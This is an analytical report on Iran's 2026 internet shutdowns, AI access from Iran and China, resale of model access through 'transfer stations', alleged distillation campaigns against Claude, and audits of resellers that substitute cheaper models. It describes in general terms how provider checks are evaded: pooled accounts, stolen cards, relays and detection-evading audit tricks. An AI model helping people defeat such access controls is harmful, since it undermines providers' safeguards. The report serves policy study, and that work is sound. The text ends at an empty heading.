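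Someone with a working connection can share it with others. Filterwatch reports that in January, Starlink owners gave access to thousands of other people. Approved users could also pass on their access, as the resale of Internet Pro SIM cards showed.

In research by ASL19 and Gazzetta on the June 2025 shutdown, 76 per cent of respondents said they had helped someone else by recommending or setting up a tool. During the January shutdown, people shared connection settings in the comments under articles on state-approved news sites. Users could not be sure who had written the settings or who was watching the traffic.

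Some tools let people communicate without sending data across the border. Noghteha, an app that passes messages directly between nearby phones over Bluetooth, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. The shutdown began on the evening of the 8th, so most of these downloads probably came in the last few hours before it or from people outside Iran. Aceto and colleagues warn that researchers found serious security flaws in Bitchat, the app Noghteha is based on, and that Noghteha's code is not public.

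From mid-March, the authorities cracked down on sharing by people who already had access. Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026) describes the second half of March as a period of closing the remaining gaps in global access. The crackdown may not fully explain the fall in approved users' traffic on 15 March, because the communications ministry ended its limited service to local media and some foreign media offices that evening, according to The New Arab.

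### What a gigabyte cost

Before the war, a gigabyte of circumvention traffic cost about 100,000 rials. For the first week or two of the second shutdown, most people could not buy access at all. Sellers then began to offer what Iranians call configurations, connection settings that worked when ordinary VPNs did not, for 4 to 7 million rials a gigabyte. Payande describes this as an increase of 40 to 50 times, but the prices given work out at 40 to 70 times. These prices come from only ten interviews, so they are not a national average.

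The price of an ordinary VPN subscription rose much less, from under $2 a month to 2 to 2.5 times that, but few VPNs could get past the allowlist. Payande suggests that configurations may have run through a limited number of controlled gateways. Approved users, or people working for the operators, may have been selling capacity on approved addresses. The leak of MCI's dialling codes shows that insiders could do this, though some sellers may not have depended on insiders.

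The average wage was 20 to 35 million tomans a month, so one gigabyte cost 1.1 to 3.5 per cent of a month's pay, or between a third of a day's pay and nearly a full day's for someone who works 26 days a month. Ten gigabytes, which is not much for a month of ordinary phone use, would have taken 11 to 35 per cent of the wage. A family could afford to send a few text messages, but most could not have paid for regular video calls or the data an online job requires.

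People on low wages were therefore the most likely to stay offline, along with those who didn't know a seller, since the trade ran by word of mouth. Satellite access did little for them because most of it was in northern Tehran, the wealthier part of the city, according to Habibinia. The black market was also the main alternative for small traders and freelancers who didn't qualify for Internet Pro.

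Circumvention remained expensive after the reopening. In the 2025 survey, 15.2 per cent of users paid for tools, and more than half of those spent less than 200,000 tomans a month. In June 2026, 6 per cent spent more than 1 million tomans, and 24.5 per cent spent less than that. If these are shares of all users, which Filterwatch doesn't state, the proportion who paid doubled in a year to about 30 per cent. A million tomans would have bought between 1.4 and 2.5 gigabytes on the wartime black market.

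### Who profits from VPN sales

Many Iranians believe that people connected to the state sell the tools for getting around its filters, and opposition outlets present this as fact. Novak (2026), in *Iran's Internet*, accuses the regime of fuelling a lucrative VPN market that benefits from censorship. Aslani (2026), in *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens*, links the market to infighting between factions. Both wrote for Iran News Update, which campaigns against the government and so has an interest in making the accusation.

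VPN sellers earn more because of filtering, since nobody would pay to reach a site that was already open. Payande's interviews and the judiciary's complaint about Internet Pro also suggest that some people made a good deal of money from scarce access.

The evidence that officials own or protect VPN businesses is much weaker. The closest is a suggestion by Filterwatch's unnamed informants that filtering companies leaked MCI's codes. Proving the wider claim would require company records or payments linking particular officials to sellers, and the published evidence doesn't seem to include any.

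The VPN trade could hardly have grown so large without some official tolerance. Sellers advertise openly on Telegram and take payment from millions of customers, and the authorities have shown with Starlink that they can trace users and freeze bank accounts. Bribes would explain why they leave many VPN sellers alone. But the government might also hesitate to shut sellers down because it knows businesses depend on VPNs, and some sellers may be too small or too well hidden to catch.

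### Three meanings of failure

Whether Iran's gateway failed depends on what it was supposed to do. It could be judged a failure if some people get through, if most people do, or if it doesn't stop the people the state most wants to stop.

Some Iranians always got around the gateway, under ordinary filtering and even during the January shutdown, the tightest Iran has imposed. Starlink owners stayed online then and shared their connections. To cut off every user, the government would have to find every Starlink terminal, and it had found only a few per cent of them.

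About three-quarters of users evade ordinary filtering. In the June 2026 survey, 71.5 per cent still used international social media, for an average of just over two hours a day, while only 24 per cent kept to domestic platforms. The government wants people to move to domestic services, and filtering makes foreign ones slower and more expensive, but most people haven't moved. The allowlist kept most people out. Satellite access reached less than 1 per cent of users even on the highest estimate, few people could afford configurations, and total traffic at the start of the second shutdown was below 1 per cent of normal.

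In January, unlike in the war, the people the state most wanted to stop were protesters and anyone who might show the world what the security forces were doing. Under ordinary filtering, they could use the same VPNs as everyone else. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref said in September that filtering weakened the state's control over security and that Iran had felt the consequences in its recent wars, according to Vesti.az, which cites the Tasnim agency. Aref had a political reason to say so, since his committee had voted to reopen the internet, but his argument is sound, because a spy's or an organiser's traffic doesn't stand out if most of the population uses encrypted tunnels.

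The allowlist hindered protesters more than witnesses. Gathering a crowd requires thousands of connected people, and a shutdown prevents that even if a few have satellite terminals. Getting a video out takes only one connection. Human rights groups told The National that satellite access had let footage of arrests and abuses reach the outside world. The shutdown still held back much of the footage. Habibinia wrote in June that videos of the January killings were surfacing now that people were online again.

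In wartime the government's main targets were spies and people who filmed military sites. It is hard to tell how many of them the allowlist stopped, because a successful spy leaves no public record. Spies were probably among the people least affected, since a foreign intelligence service can give its agents satellite equipment. Almost every day, Iranian agencies announced the arrest of people accused of sending images to opposition media. If the charges were true, they suggest that images were still getting out. In July, after the internet had reopened, the intelligence ministry warned that sending material to outlets on its list of hostile media could bring five to ten years in prison.

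## Foreign AI services at the Iranian and Chinese borders

An Iranian who gets past the state's filters may still be unable to use a foreign AI model, because the company that runs it can refuse the connection. Iran's gateway filters requests by destination, protocol or sender, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic screen them mainly by the country where the user seems to be. A VPN gets past both checks because it hides ChatGPT's name from the filter and the user's Iranian IP address from OpenAI. A white SIM card bypasses only the state's filters. Its owner can open Instagram directly but still connects to OpenAI from an Iranian address, and so may need a VPN for ChatGPT.

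The Chinese government and American AI companies both deliberately block people in China from using the companies' services. People in Iran also face barriers from both their government and the companies, but the Iranian government has sometimes wanted them to have access.

### What US sanctions allow

American companies may not supply services to Iran without permission from the US Treasury. A standing permission called General License D-2 covers much of the consumer internet, and companies can rely on it without applying. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes its purpose as helping Iranians use the internet, educational platforms and communication tools. The Treasury issued it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The license's examples include social media, video calls, online learning and automatic translation, but not chatbots.

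A company could reasonably argue that the licence covers a chatbot used for study or translation. The argument is weaker when a business uses API access to build a product. The licence also excludes most services to the Iranian government, and a chatbot company can't easily tell a ministry employee from any other user.

Jafarbeklou thinks companies over-comply, refusing more than the law requires. They have good reason to be cautious, because they can be penalized for wrongly serving Iran, but if they wrongly refuse, they lose only customers who can't pay by Visa or Mastercard. The isolation of Iranian academics predates the return of UN sanctions in late 2025, which Jafarbeklou blames for it. Payande's *Breaking the Web* (2024) had already described sanctions cutting Iranians off from cloud services, and the main American chatbots have refused Iran since they launched, according to the Fars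 report that Gooya News relayed.

Behzad Akbari, who runs TIC, says the United States has closed about 30 per cent of the internet's main sites and services to Iranians, including AI models, graphics software, cloud services and programming tools. The report quoting him doesn't explain how he counted, and because he runs Iran's own gateway, he has an interest in drawing attention to foreign restrictions. It also says Iranian sites recently lost access to some of the security certificates that encrypted connections depend on, which disrupted banking. Even a bank that keeps its servers in Iran can depend on a foreign company for these certificates.

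Iranians have had different experiences with different companies. In *Google's Over-Compliance is Doing the Regime's Job*, an open letter from a developer in Iran, Habibi complains that Google refuses access but says the paid version of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok both work. A reply on Google's forum for AI developers confirms that Google doesn't offer its Gemini API in Iran and suggests open-source models instead. But Fars lists Grok among the services closed to Iranians. The Iranian government may have been responsible for the access that Habibi attributed to tolerance by OpenAI and xAI.

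### ChatGPT by way of Azerbaijan

On 3 May 2025, a user in Iran posted on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT had opened without a VPN (*Access to ChatGPT from Iran without VPN (May 2025)*, 2025). The user had checked that the connection had an Iranian IP address and that OpenAI still did not list Iran as a supported country. Another user in the thread guessed that OpenAI had lifted the restriction, but Fars credits the communications ministry with bypassing the block.

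The user's check doesn't rule out the ministry's involvement. If the ministry sent only ChatGPT's traffic through a relay abroad, a site that shows visitors their IP address would still have shown an Iranian one, while OpenAI would have received the request from an address in another country.

There is some evidence of such a relay. *آذربایجان با انتقال ترافیک اینترنت ایران در رده‌بندی جهانی مصرف ChatGPT سوم شد* (2026), from the Iranian technology site Digiato, reported in June that Azerbaijan had risen to third place in a world ranking of ChatGPT use because Iranian traffic was passing through it. Azerbaijan has about a ninth of Iran's population, so if the ranking was per head, even moderate Iranian use would have raised its position a good deal. Iranians who chose VPN servers in Azerbaijan could also account for part of the rise.

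If Fars is right, the ministry was running a national route to a foreign AI service without the provider's consent. The route apparently stopped working around 20 October 2026, and nobody has explained why. But a relay used by a whole country sends heavy traffic from a few addresses, which makes it easy for a provider to notice and block.

### Which services worked in 2026, and for whom

For at least the first ten days of the January shutdown, almost nobody in Iran could use a foreign AI service. Google Search came back on 18 January. A week later, the Iranian business news site Eghtesad Online (2026) reported that the public could again use "certain artificial intelligence platforms" and that the easing of restrictions had begun in Isfahan and Fars provinces. AI-Radar's *Internet Blackout in Iran and Local Alternatives*, a weaker source, lists ChatGPT and the Chinese service DeepSeek among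 the few sites that worked after 400 hours, which would also be about 25 January.

*A Month of Iran's Internet* (Filterwatch, 2026) lists the services admitted at the end of the month. ChatGPT and GitHub were the only AI and developer tools on the list, and access still varied by internet provider. The list also included PlayStation and Samsung's website, but not LinkedIn, which had been open before the shutdown. Aceto and colleagues repeat Filterwatch's list, so they don't independently confirm it.

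Filterwatch thinks the authorities were restoring the core of the digital economy while keeping social media closed. ChatGPT suited that policy because it helps programmers work without giving protesters a way to gather a crowd.

The second shutdown took away much of what the January list had allowed. In early April, ASL19 (2026) named Google Search and GitHub among the services that ordinary people had lost. It did not mention ChatGPT, but international traffic was so low that few people can have been using it. Some foreign sites became accessible again later that month. In The National (2026), Cloudflare attributed a small rise in traffic to Internet Pro and "increased allow-listing of external sites", but did not name the sites.

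Iran International's *Iran's internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026) relays a *Shargh* report that software developers in Iran still could not reliably use many AI coding assistants in late May. *Shargh* said such tools speed up writing software by up to 50 per cent, so Iranian freelancers were losing ground to foreign competitors even when they could get online.

People with special access were better off, though it is unclear by how much. None of the known Internet Pro profiles mentions AI. Saremifar infers that the business profile lets companies use foreign APIs, because it opens the protocols that link offices to servers abroad. A company with an office in Dubai, for example, could then send its requests from there and also avoid OpenAI's block. White SIM cards removed the Iranian restrictions but not the American ones.

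Once the internet reopened on 26 May, the public could use ChatGPT again, if Digiato's explanation of the Azerbaijani ranking is right.

### The Amnafzar document

A document that circulated in the spring of 2026 treats AI as a separate stage in reopening the internet. It names Rasoul Jalili's research team at the company Amnafzar Gostar Sharif as its author, but nobody appears to have confirmed that it is genuine. RaazNet's *Iran's New Internet Censorship and Digital Surveillance Architecture* (2026), which describes it in the most detail, makes its conclusions conditional on the document being genuine.

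The title, in RaazNet's translation, describes a technical report on how to design and run "Smart and Sustainable Internet Censorship". The document lists the secretariat of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace and TIC's technical deputy as recipients. It proposes restoring access in four stages:

1. Ease the restrictions on domestic services.
2. Put critical websites on an allowlist.
3. Begin the "controlled restoration" of AI platforms.
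4. Reopen some network protocols.

The document also recommends opening critical websites on mobile networks first, so that officials can monitor use more closely for 48 hours and identify anyone who misuses the access. It also proposes limits on file sharing in domestic messaging apps and a filter to detect WARP, Cloudflare's VPN. Several of the proposals match those in the leaked plan that ASL19 described, and the two may be the same document.

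Jalili is a plausible author. He sits on the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, and in May he went to court to challenge the resolution that set up the president's committee on internet policy. Filterwatch adds that he co-founded several security companies and once headed the network security centre at Sharif University of Technology.

The order of the stages also resembles what happened in January. Domestic messaging returned on about the 17th, Google Search on the 18th and some AI platforms by the 25th, and users found more VPNs working on the 27th. The document became public months later, so a forger could have copied this sequence from the news. If it was written beforehand, the match would be strong evidence that it is genuine. The May reopening fits less well, because fixed lines came back about four hours before mobile networks. Officials may have ignored the advice, or never received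 it.

RaazNet doesn't report what "controlled" would mean for an AI platform. A border gateway could limit who uses ChatGPT, when and how much, but not what they ask. To control their questions, the state would need either an operator that decrypted the traffic before sending it on or a model of its own.

### Iran's own platform

In March 2025 the vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, presented a prototype of a national AI platform developed with Sharif University. He promised it would work even if Iran lost its foreign connections. It would therefore fit naturally into the NIN, alongside domestic search and messaging.

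There seems to be no published test comparing the platform with foreign models, and no reliable count of its users. But the government's behaviour suggests the platform is a poor substitute. The authorities put ChatGPT on a very short list in January, and the communications ministry reportedly maintained a special route to it. In May, *Shargh*'s developers complained about losing foreign tools.

Some Iranians replaced ChatGPT with models on their own computers during the January shutdown. AI-Radar mentions Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion. Anyone who had already downloaded one could use it offline. These models can translate a letter or explain a short program, but Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, has more than 200 times as many parameters and can do far harder work.

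### China approves models before the public can use them

The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT outright, as Lantern's *Access ChatGPT from anywhere* notes. China's border filters forge DNS answers and break connections, much as Iran's do. The government has also pressured app stores. In August 2023, shortly before new rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

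The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services cover services offered to the public in China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The provider applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which reviews the application and passes it to the national office.

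The assessment tests what the model writes. A technical standard from 2024 required a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The 5 per cent limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political.

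The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. A company that builds an app on an approved model needs only a simpler registration with a local office. The rules exempt models that an organisation uses internally. They also let the CAC have foreign services blocked if those services break Chinese law.

China has therefore moved most control over content from the border to the provider. The border filter only has to block unapproved services, while approved companies can read every question and are legally responsible for the answers. Iran has no comparable arrangement for foreign AI, so its choice at the border is largely between admitting ChatGPT and blocking it.

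Foreign companies offering AI features in China usually use a Chinese model. Samsung put Baidu's technology into Galaxy phones sold there, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use his company's models in iPhones sold in China. Microsoft's Azure, by contrast, provided OpenAI's models to customers in China, but eventually served only businesses.

Some people in China still use foreign models through VPNs, offices abroad and resellers, but it is not known how many. In 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent. This shows that a well-funded group could get access, but not what ordinary people do.

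### Whether Iran could copy China

By one measure, Iran and China now restrict the internet about equally. Radio Farda (2026) reports that Freedom House cut Iran's internet freedom score from 13 to 9 out of 100, which puts it with China and Myanmar at the bottom of the ranking. But the restrictions affect access to AI differently in the two countries. A Chinese user who can't open ChatGPT can choose from hundreds of approved services, some of them built on models close to the frontier, and so needs a particular reason to evade the block. About three-quarters of Iranian internet users already have a tool for evading the filters, often to use Instagram or Telegram, and they can use the same tool to open Claude or Gemini.

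Iran's deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, argued on 9 May that the difference between Iran and China can't be overcome. According to RFE/RL, he called the Chinese model "in no way feasible" for Iran because it depends on more than a billion people and a vast domestic digital market. He also said long shutdowns themselves threaten national security. Iran International's *Iran security bodies pursuing China-style internet controls, deputy minister says* (2026) reports that he warned the China-style approach would divide people with privileged access from everyone else and could cause unrest.

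The second shutdown supports his point about cost. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses of up to $40 million a day and indirect losses of up to $80 million. The government restored international internet access after 88 days, and in the following month's survey only 24 per cent of users kept to domestic platforms. Aryan Eqbal, a network researcher quoted by RFE/RL, thinks advocates of tighter control want to copy China's coercion without the economy that lets Beijing absorb the cost. Amin Sabeti, founder of the security research group CERTFA, told Iran International that Iran imports its censorship technology and lacks much of the expertise behind China's system.

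But a country doesn't need a large market to close its internet border. Iran did so twice in 2026, and Turkmenistan, with only a few million people, has one of the most heavily censored networks in the world. Countries can also filter traffic with imported equipment. A large market matters because it can pay for domestic services good enough to make the closure tolerable. Even so, size isn't enough, since India has as many people as China and still relies heavily on American platforms. Chitsaz is right that Iran couldn't easily reproduce China's domestic internet, but its security bodies might still be able to impose a poorer version.

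His argument is weaker for AI than for the internet as a whole. A small country struggles to replace WhatsApp because a new messaging app is of little use until a person's friends join it, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user. Iran can also download a frontier model that a Chinese company has already trained, so it doesn't need a market large enough to pay for training one.

Running such a model would also be affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that infrastructure for government and critical services would cost up to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly equal to one week of the shutdown's direct losses at Kolahi's upper figure. Serving the whole public would cost more, and the estimate assumes a government that can buy the hardware. US controls bar Iran from lawfully importing advanced American AI chips, so the number of chips Iran can obtain limits a domestic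 chatbot more than the size of its population does.

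## Company country lists and the resale of model access

OpenAI supports its API only in the countries on its list, and it refuses users in Iran and mainland China because neither is listed. Azerbaijan is listed, which would explain how a relay there could carry Iranian requests to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend anyone who uses its services from an unlisted country or offers them to people there.

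Anthropic and Google also restrict access by region. They exclude Iran largely because of sanctions, but excluding China is more of a choice, which Anthropic attributes to national security.

### What each check establishes

To enforce a country list, a company has to guess where its customers are. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who has studied how people in China access Claude, describes the checks Anthropic has added over time. To register, a customer needs a phone number and a credit card from a supported country, and a billing address that matches the card. In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but only when a particular use or a warning sign on the account triggers the check.

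Each kind of check supplies a different piece of evidence:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Where the traffic last entered the open internet | Where the person is |
| Code sent by text message | Someone could read that phone's messages at sign-up | Who it was, and who uses the account now |
| Payment card and billing address | A bank in a supported country issued the card | Whether the person paying is the person using the model |
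| Company records | A business exists and has declared its owners | Who really controls it, and whom it lets use the account |
| Photo ID and live selfie | Someone who looks like the photo took part in the check | Who sends the requests afterwards |
| Pattern of use | Several accounts behave alike or act together | Who runs them, and from which country |

Most of these checks apply to the person who opens the account. If that person shares it, the company has the same problem as an Iranian operator whose approved customer shares a SIM card. None of the checks reliably shows nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that, under the US order of June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer rather than sort them by nationality.

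The checks can also block people the company means to serve. OpenAI warns that customers who travel to an unsupported country may have trouble logging in, and that some still get an error after they return home. It suggests clearing the browser's cookies, so the browser may still be storing the earlier location. OpenAI also blocks anyone who pays by a method from an unsupported country. This would exclude a Chinese student in London who pays with a card from a Chinese bank, even though the UK is a supported country.

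### The ownership rule

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could lawfully get around Anthropic's country list by opening a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this by barring any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, wherever it operates. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions.

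Under the new rule, Anthropic would refuse a software firm in Singapore that is 60 per cent owned by a company in Shenzhen. It would do so even if the firm had local staff, a Singaporean phone number and a Singaporean bank card, and passed every check on its location. Moving to London would not help, and neither would routing the Shenzhen company's stake through a Dutch holding company, because indirect ownership counts too.

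If the Shenzhen company cut its stake to 45 per cent, the firm would fall below the ownership threshold, but the ban could still apply because it also covers control. A shareholder with 45 per cent can control a company when many small shareholders hold the rest. The announcement does not define control below 50 per cent, so Anthropic would have to judge such a case itself.

Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad is no better able to refuse. That is a reasonable ground for considering who owns a company, not just where it is based. The rule is also very broad, since it excludes a Shenzhen-owned games studio as well as a military supplier. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups it could affect. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI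 security concerns* (2025) described it as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company, and one that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

The rule is hard to enforce. Anthropic cannot identify a company's shareholders from an IP address, so it depends on company registers and customers' declarations, which may name a nominee who holds shares for someone else. The rule also applies only to organisations, so a Chinese citizen living in Singapore can still open a personal account, and Anthropic cannot easily tell whether he uses it for his employer's work.

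In April 2026, seven months after the change, Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world. Qian thinks this reflects users in China whose traffic exits through Singapore. But Singapore is also rich and has many software companies, so the ranking alone does not show how much of the use comes from China.

### Transfer stations

Most people in China who want Claude buy access through what Chinese developers call a transfer station, a server abroad that forwards a customer's request to Anthropic from an account that looks legitimate and sends back the answer. The customer pays in yuan through a Chinese payment app and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign card. Qian found professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the buyers.

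A transfer station is usually one link in a supply chain. Some suppliers acquire accounts in bulk, and others provide phone numbers, payment cards or identities that will pass a check. The station pools the accounts, spreads its customers' requests across them and replaces any that Anthropic bans. Smaller resellers then buy from the station and sell to individuals. Few participants handle more than one or two of these steps. Shutting down one operator therefore doesn't affect the supply of accounts or the demand for them, and Qian estimates that a new proxy can be running within hours.

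Anthropic and the Chinese state both block Claude in China, but only Anthropic is trying hard to stop this trade. The state could do more, because most transfer stations have not gone through its approval process for AI services and are therefore illegal. But Qian judges that Beijing is not very motivated to keep its developers away from American models, and that the authorities mostly leave small operators alone.

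Some stations charge as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price. Part of the discount comes from cheap access, such as trial credit, educational discounts and shared flat-rate subscriptions. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found similar methods, as well as the use of stolen credit cards. Operators can also save money by serving a cheaper model than the one they advertise.

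The other possible source of income is selling records of customers' work. A transfer station can keep every question and answer that passes through it, and records of a good model solving real programming problems are valuable for training other models. Several Chinese developers told Qian that operators sell these records and use cheap access to attract customers. Qian could not verify how common this is.

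Anthropic also sells its models through large cloud platforms, and resellers hold accounts both there and with Anthropic directly, so a ban on one platform does not end their access through the others. Some intermediaries remove information about the end user before passing on a request. Selling through many channels brings a provider more customers but leaves it with less information about each one.

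### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of doing it to Claude without permission. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges:

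| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the laboratories through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It also says other companies had seen some of the same activity. It traced certain accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

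These details make the accusation more credible than a count alone would. Still, Anthropic has not published the underlying records, it competes with all three laboratories, and it used the findings to argue for export controls it already supported. Its announcement includes no response from the companies, and none of them appears to have responded publicly to the figures.

Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but it doesn't say whether the 24,000 accounts include these. If they do, most of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller whose customers included ordinary programmers. Qian similarly criticizes Anthropic and the White House for treating the proxies as something the laboratories had designed for distillation, when a much larger retail market already existed.

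Later disclosures widened the accusation. A White House memo of 23 April referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued on 8 September, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories Anthropic had named, and lists GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude. The US agencies date the activity back to at least late 2024 and think the Chinese government probably knew of it.

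In the same month, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Hacker News, one Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges. That is about nine times the February total for all three laboratories. Anthropic had announced new detection tools and stricter account checks in February, so either those measures did not stop the largest operation or they helped the company find traffic it had been missing.

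ClawBeat also reports that some laboratories bought users' transcripts from resellers, which supports what the Chinese developers told Qian about the trade in records. A laboratory that buys transcripts can obtain Claude's answers without holding an account.

How much the Chinese laboratories gained is still disputed. The US agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how much text a laboratory collected, but measuring how much that text improved its model would require comparing versions trained with and without it, which only the laboratory could do.

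### Whether resellers deliver the model they advertise

A reseller's customer chooses a model by name but can't see which model produces the replies. Researchers have tested several times whether resellers supply the chosen model by sending the same questions to resellers and to the official service.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published the first audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*. They searched the code that researchers publish with their papers and found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access and ignore the provider's regional limits. The services appeared in 187 academic papers. They tested three of the 17 in depth, with eight models each, though Qian writes that they audited all 17. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and identifies the known model whose answers are most similar.

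Three other studies used different methods. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained software to recognise each model by how it sets out its reasoning on maths, science and geography questions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked for obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same answer even when it is wrong. In November, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used questions that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 usually get right and cheaper models often miss.

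| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 models as sold by 3 services | 11 (46%) resembled a different model |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5 as sold by 9 services | 13% to 97% of answers recognised as GPT-5, against 97% from OpenAI itself |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 models as sold by 6 services | 7 (25%) differed from the official model, 6 of them Claude models |
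| Wu and colleagues | 20 services | 9 (45%) differed from the official model on at least one of two models |

The 46 per cent figure is the most quoted and probably the least reliable. When Zhang and colleagues checked LLMmap on servers they had set up themselves, it gave false alarms 3 per cent of the time. LLMmap also correctly identified all eight official models. But in a test by Fang and colleagues, it wrongly rejected five of 16 genuine models. And in four of Zhang's eleven mismatches, the answers resembled a newer or stronger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller would rarely have a reason to make that kind of swap, so some of these mismatches may be errors by the tool.

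The other results are harder to dismiss but also have limits. Two of the seven models that Fang and colleagues flagged were close to the threshold. Wu and colleagues detect a difference in accuracy, which could come from a cheaper model, hidden instructions or changed settings. They tested only services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal, which would have excluded many of the transfer stations that people in China use. They also sent every request from the United States.

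No audit took a random sample, so none gives a rate for the whole market. *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026), a study by the vendor BazaarLink, found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints, and at only two when it required repeated evidence. Vendors' figures deserve less weight, but the academic groups also found honest sellers. Five of the nine services that sold GPT-5 to Lin and colleagues scored 89 per cent or more. Substitution is common enough that a buyer can't trust the label, but it is far from universal.

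A service may provide the right model without its full ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services that Zhang and colleagues tested, but its score on a set of medical exam questions fell from about 84 per cent to 37 per cent. They suspect that the services used the real model but limited how much it could reason, which saves money. Wu and colleagues found five services that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more words and word fragments of input than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, where they could check the account balance, the service charged for the extra input.

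Evidence is mixed on whether paying more gets a buyer an honest service. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and quality. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive tiers at the same seven platforms, which is a better test because it rules out differences between operators. They flagged Claude Opus 4.6 on the cheap tier at five platforms and on the expensive tier at one. Wu and colleagues found problems at seven of ten cheap services and two of ten others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

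Checking whether a seller is providing the model it advertises now costs less than five cents. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 250 requests that repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. But the audit requires a record of the official model's answers, which a buyer in an unsupported country would have to get from someone else. A seller that recognises the test questions can also pass them to the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one.

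Some resellers fraudulently supply a weaker model that anyone can download to customers who think they have got past a provider's country list. This fraud slightly helps providers trying to keep a model out of a country. It also means that counts of resold access overstate access to frontier models.

### Why spread-out accounts are hard to find

Anthropic's February figures imply an average of about 690 exchanges per account. A programmer with a busy coding agent could send that many in ordinary work. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each, but a company with a product built on Claude may send far more.

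A prompt's content doesn't reliably show whether it is part of a distillation effort either. Anthropic published an example, modelled on prompts it had seen many times, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any business might send such a prompt, and it became suspicious only because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts and all exercised the same narrow ability. The provider can't rely on location, because it sees the proxy's address rather than the user's. A reseller's traffic also includes requests from many people who have nothing to do with distillation.

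Providers detect campaigns by the coordination between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in matching patterns at the same times. Detection therefore works best against large operations with a single purpose. It works much less well against one person with one borrowed account, and Qian worries that this person could be seeking help with a weapon. The provider could still refuse the dangerous question, but it would not learn who had asked it.

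A stricter filter would catch more fraudulent accounts but would also flag more honest customers. Suppose that there are 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 10 million genuine ones, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent accounts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 100,000 genuine ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be genuine. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever honest users greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. This is a good reason to check a flagged account further before closing it.

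### What identity checks cost

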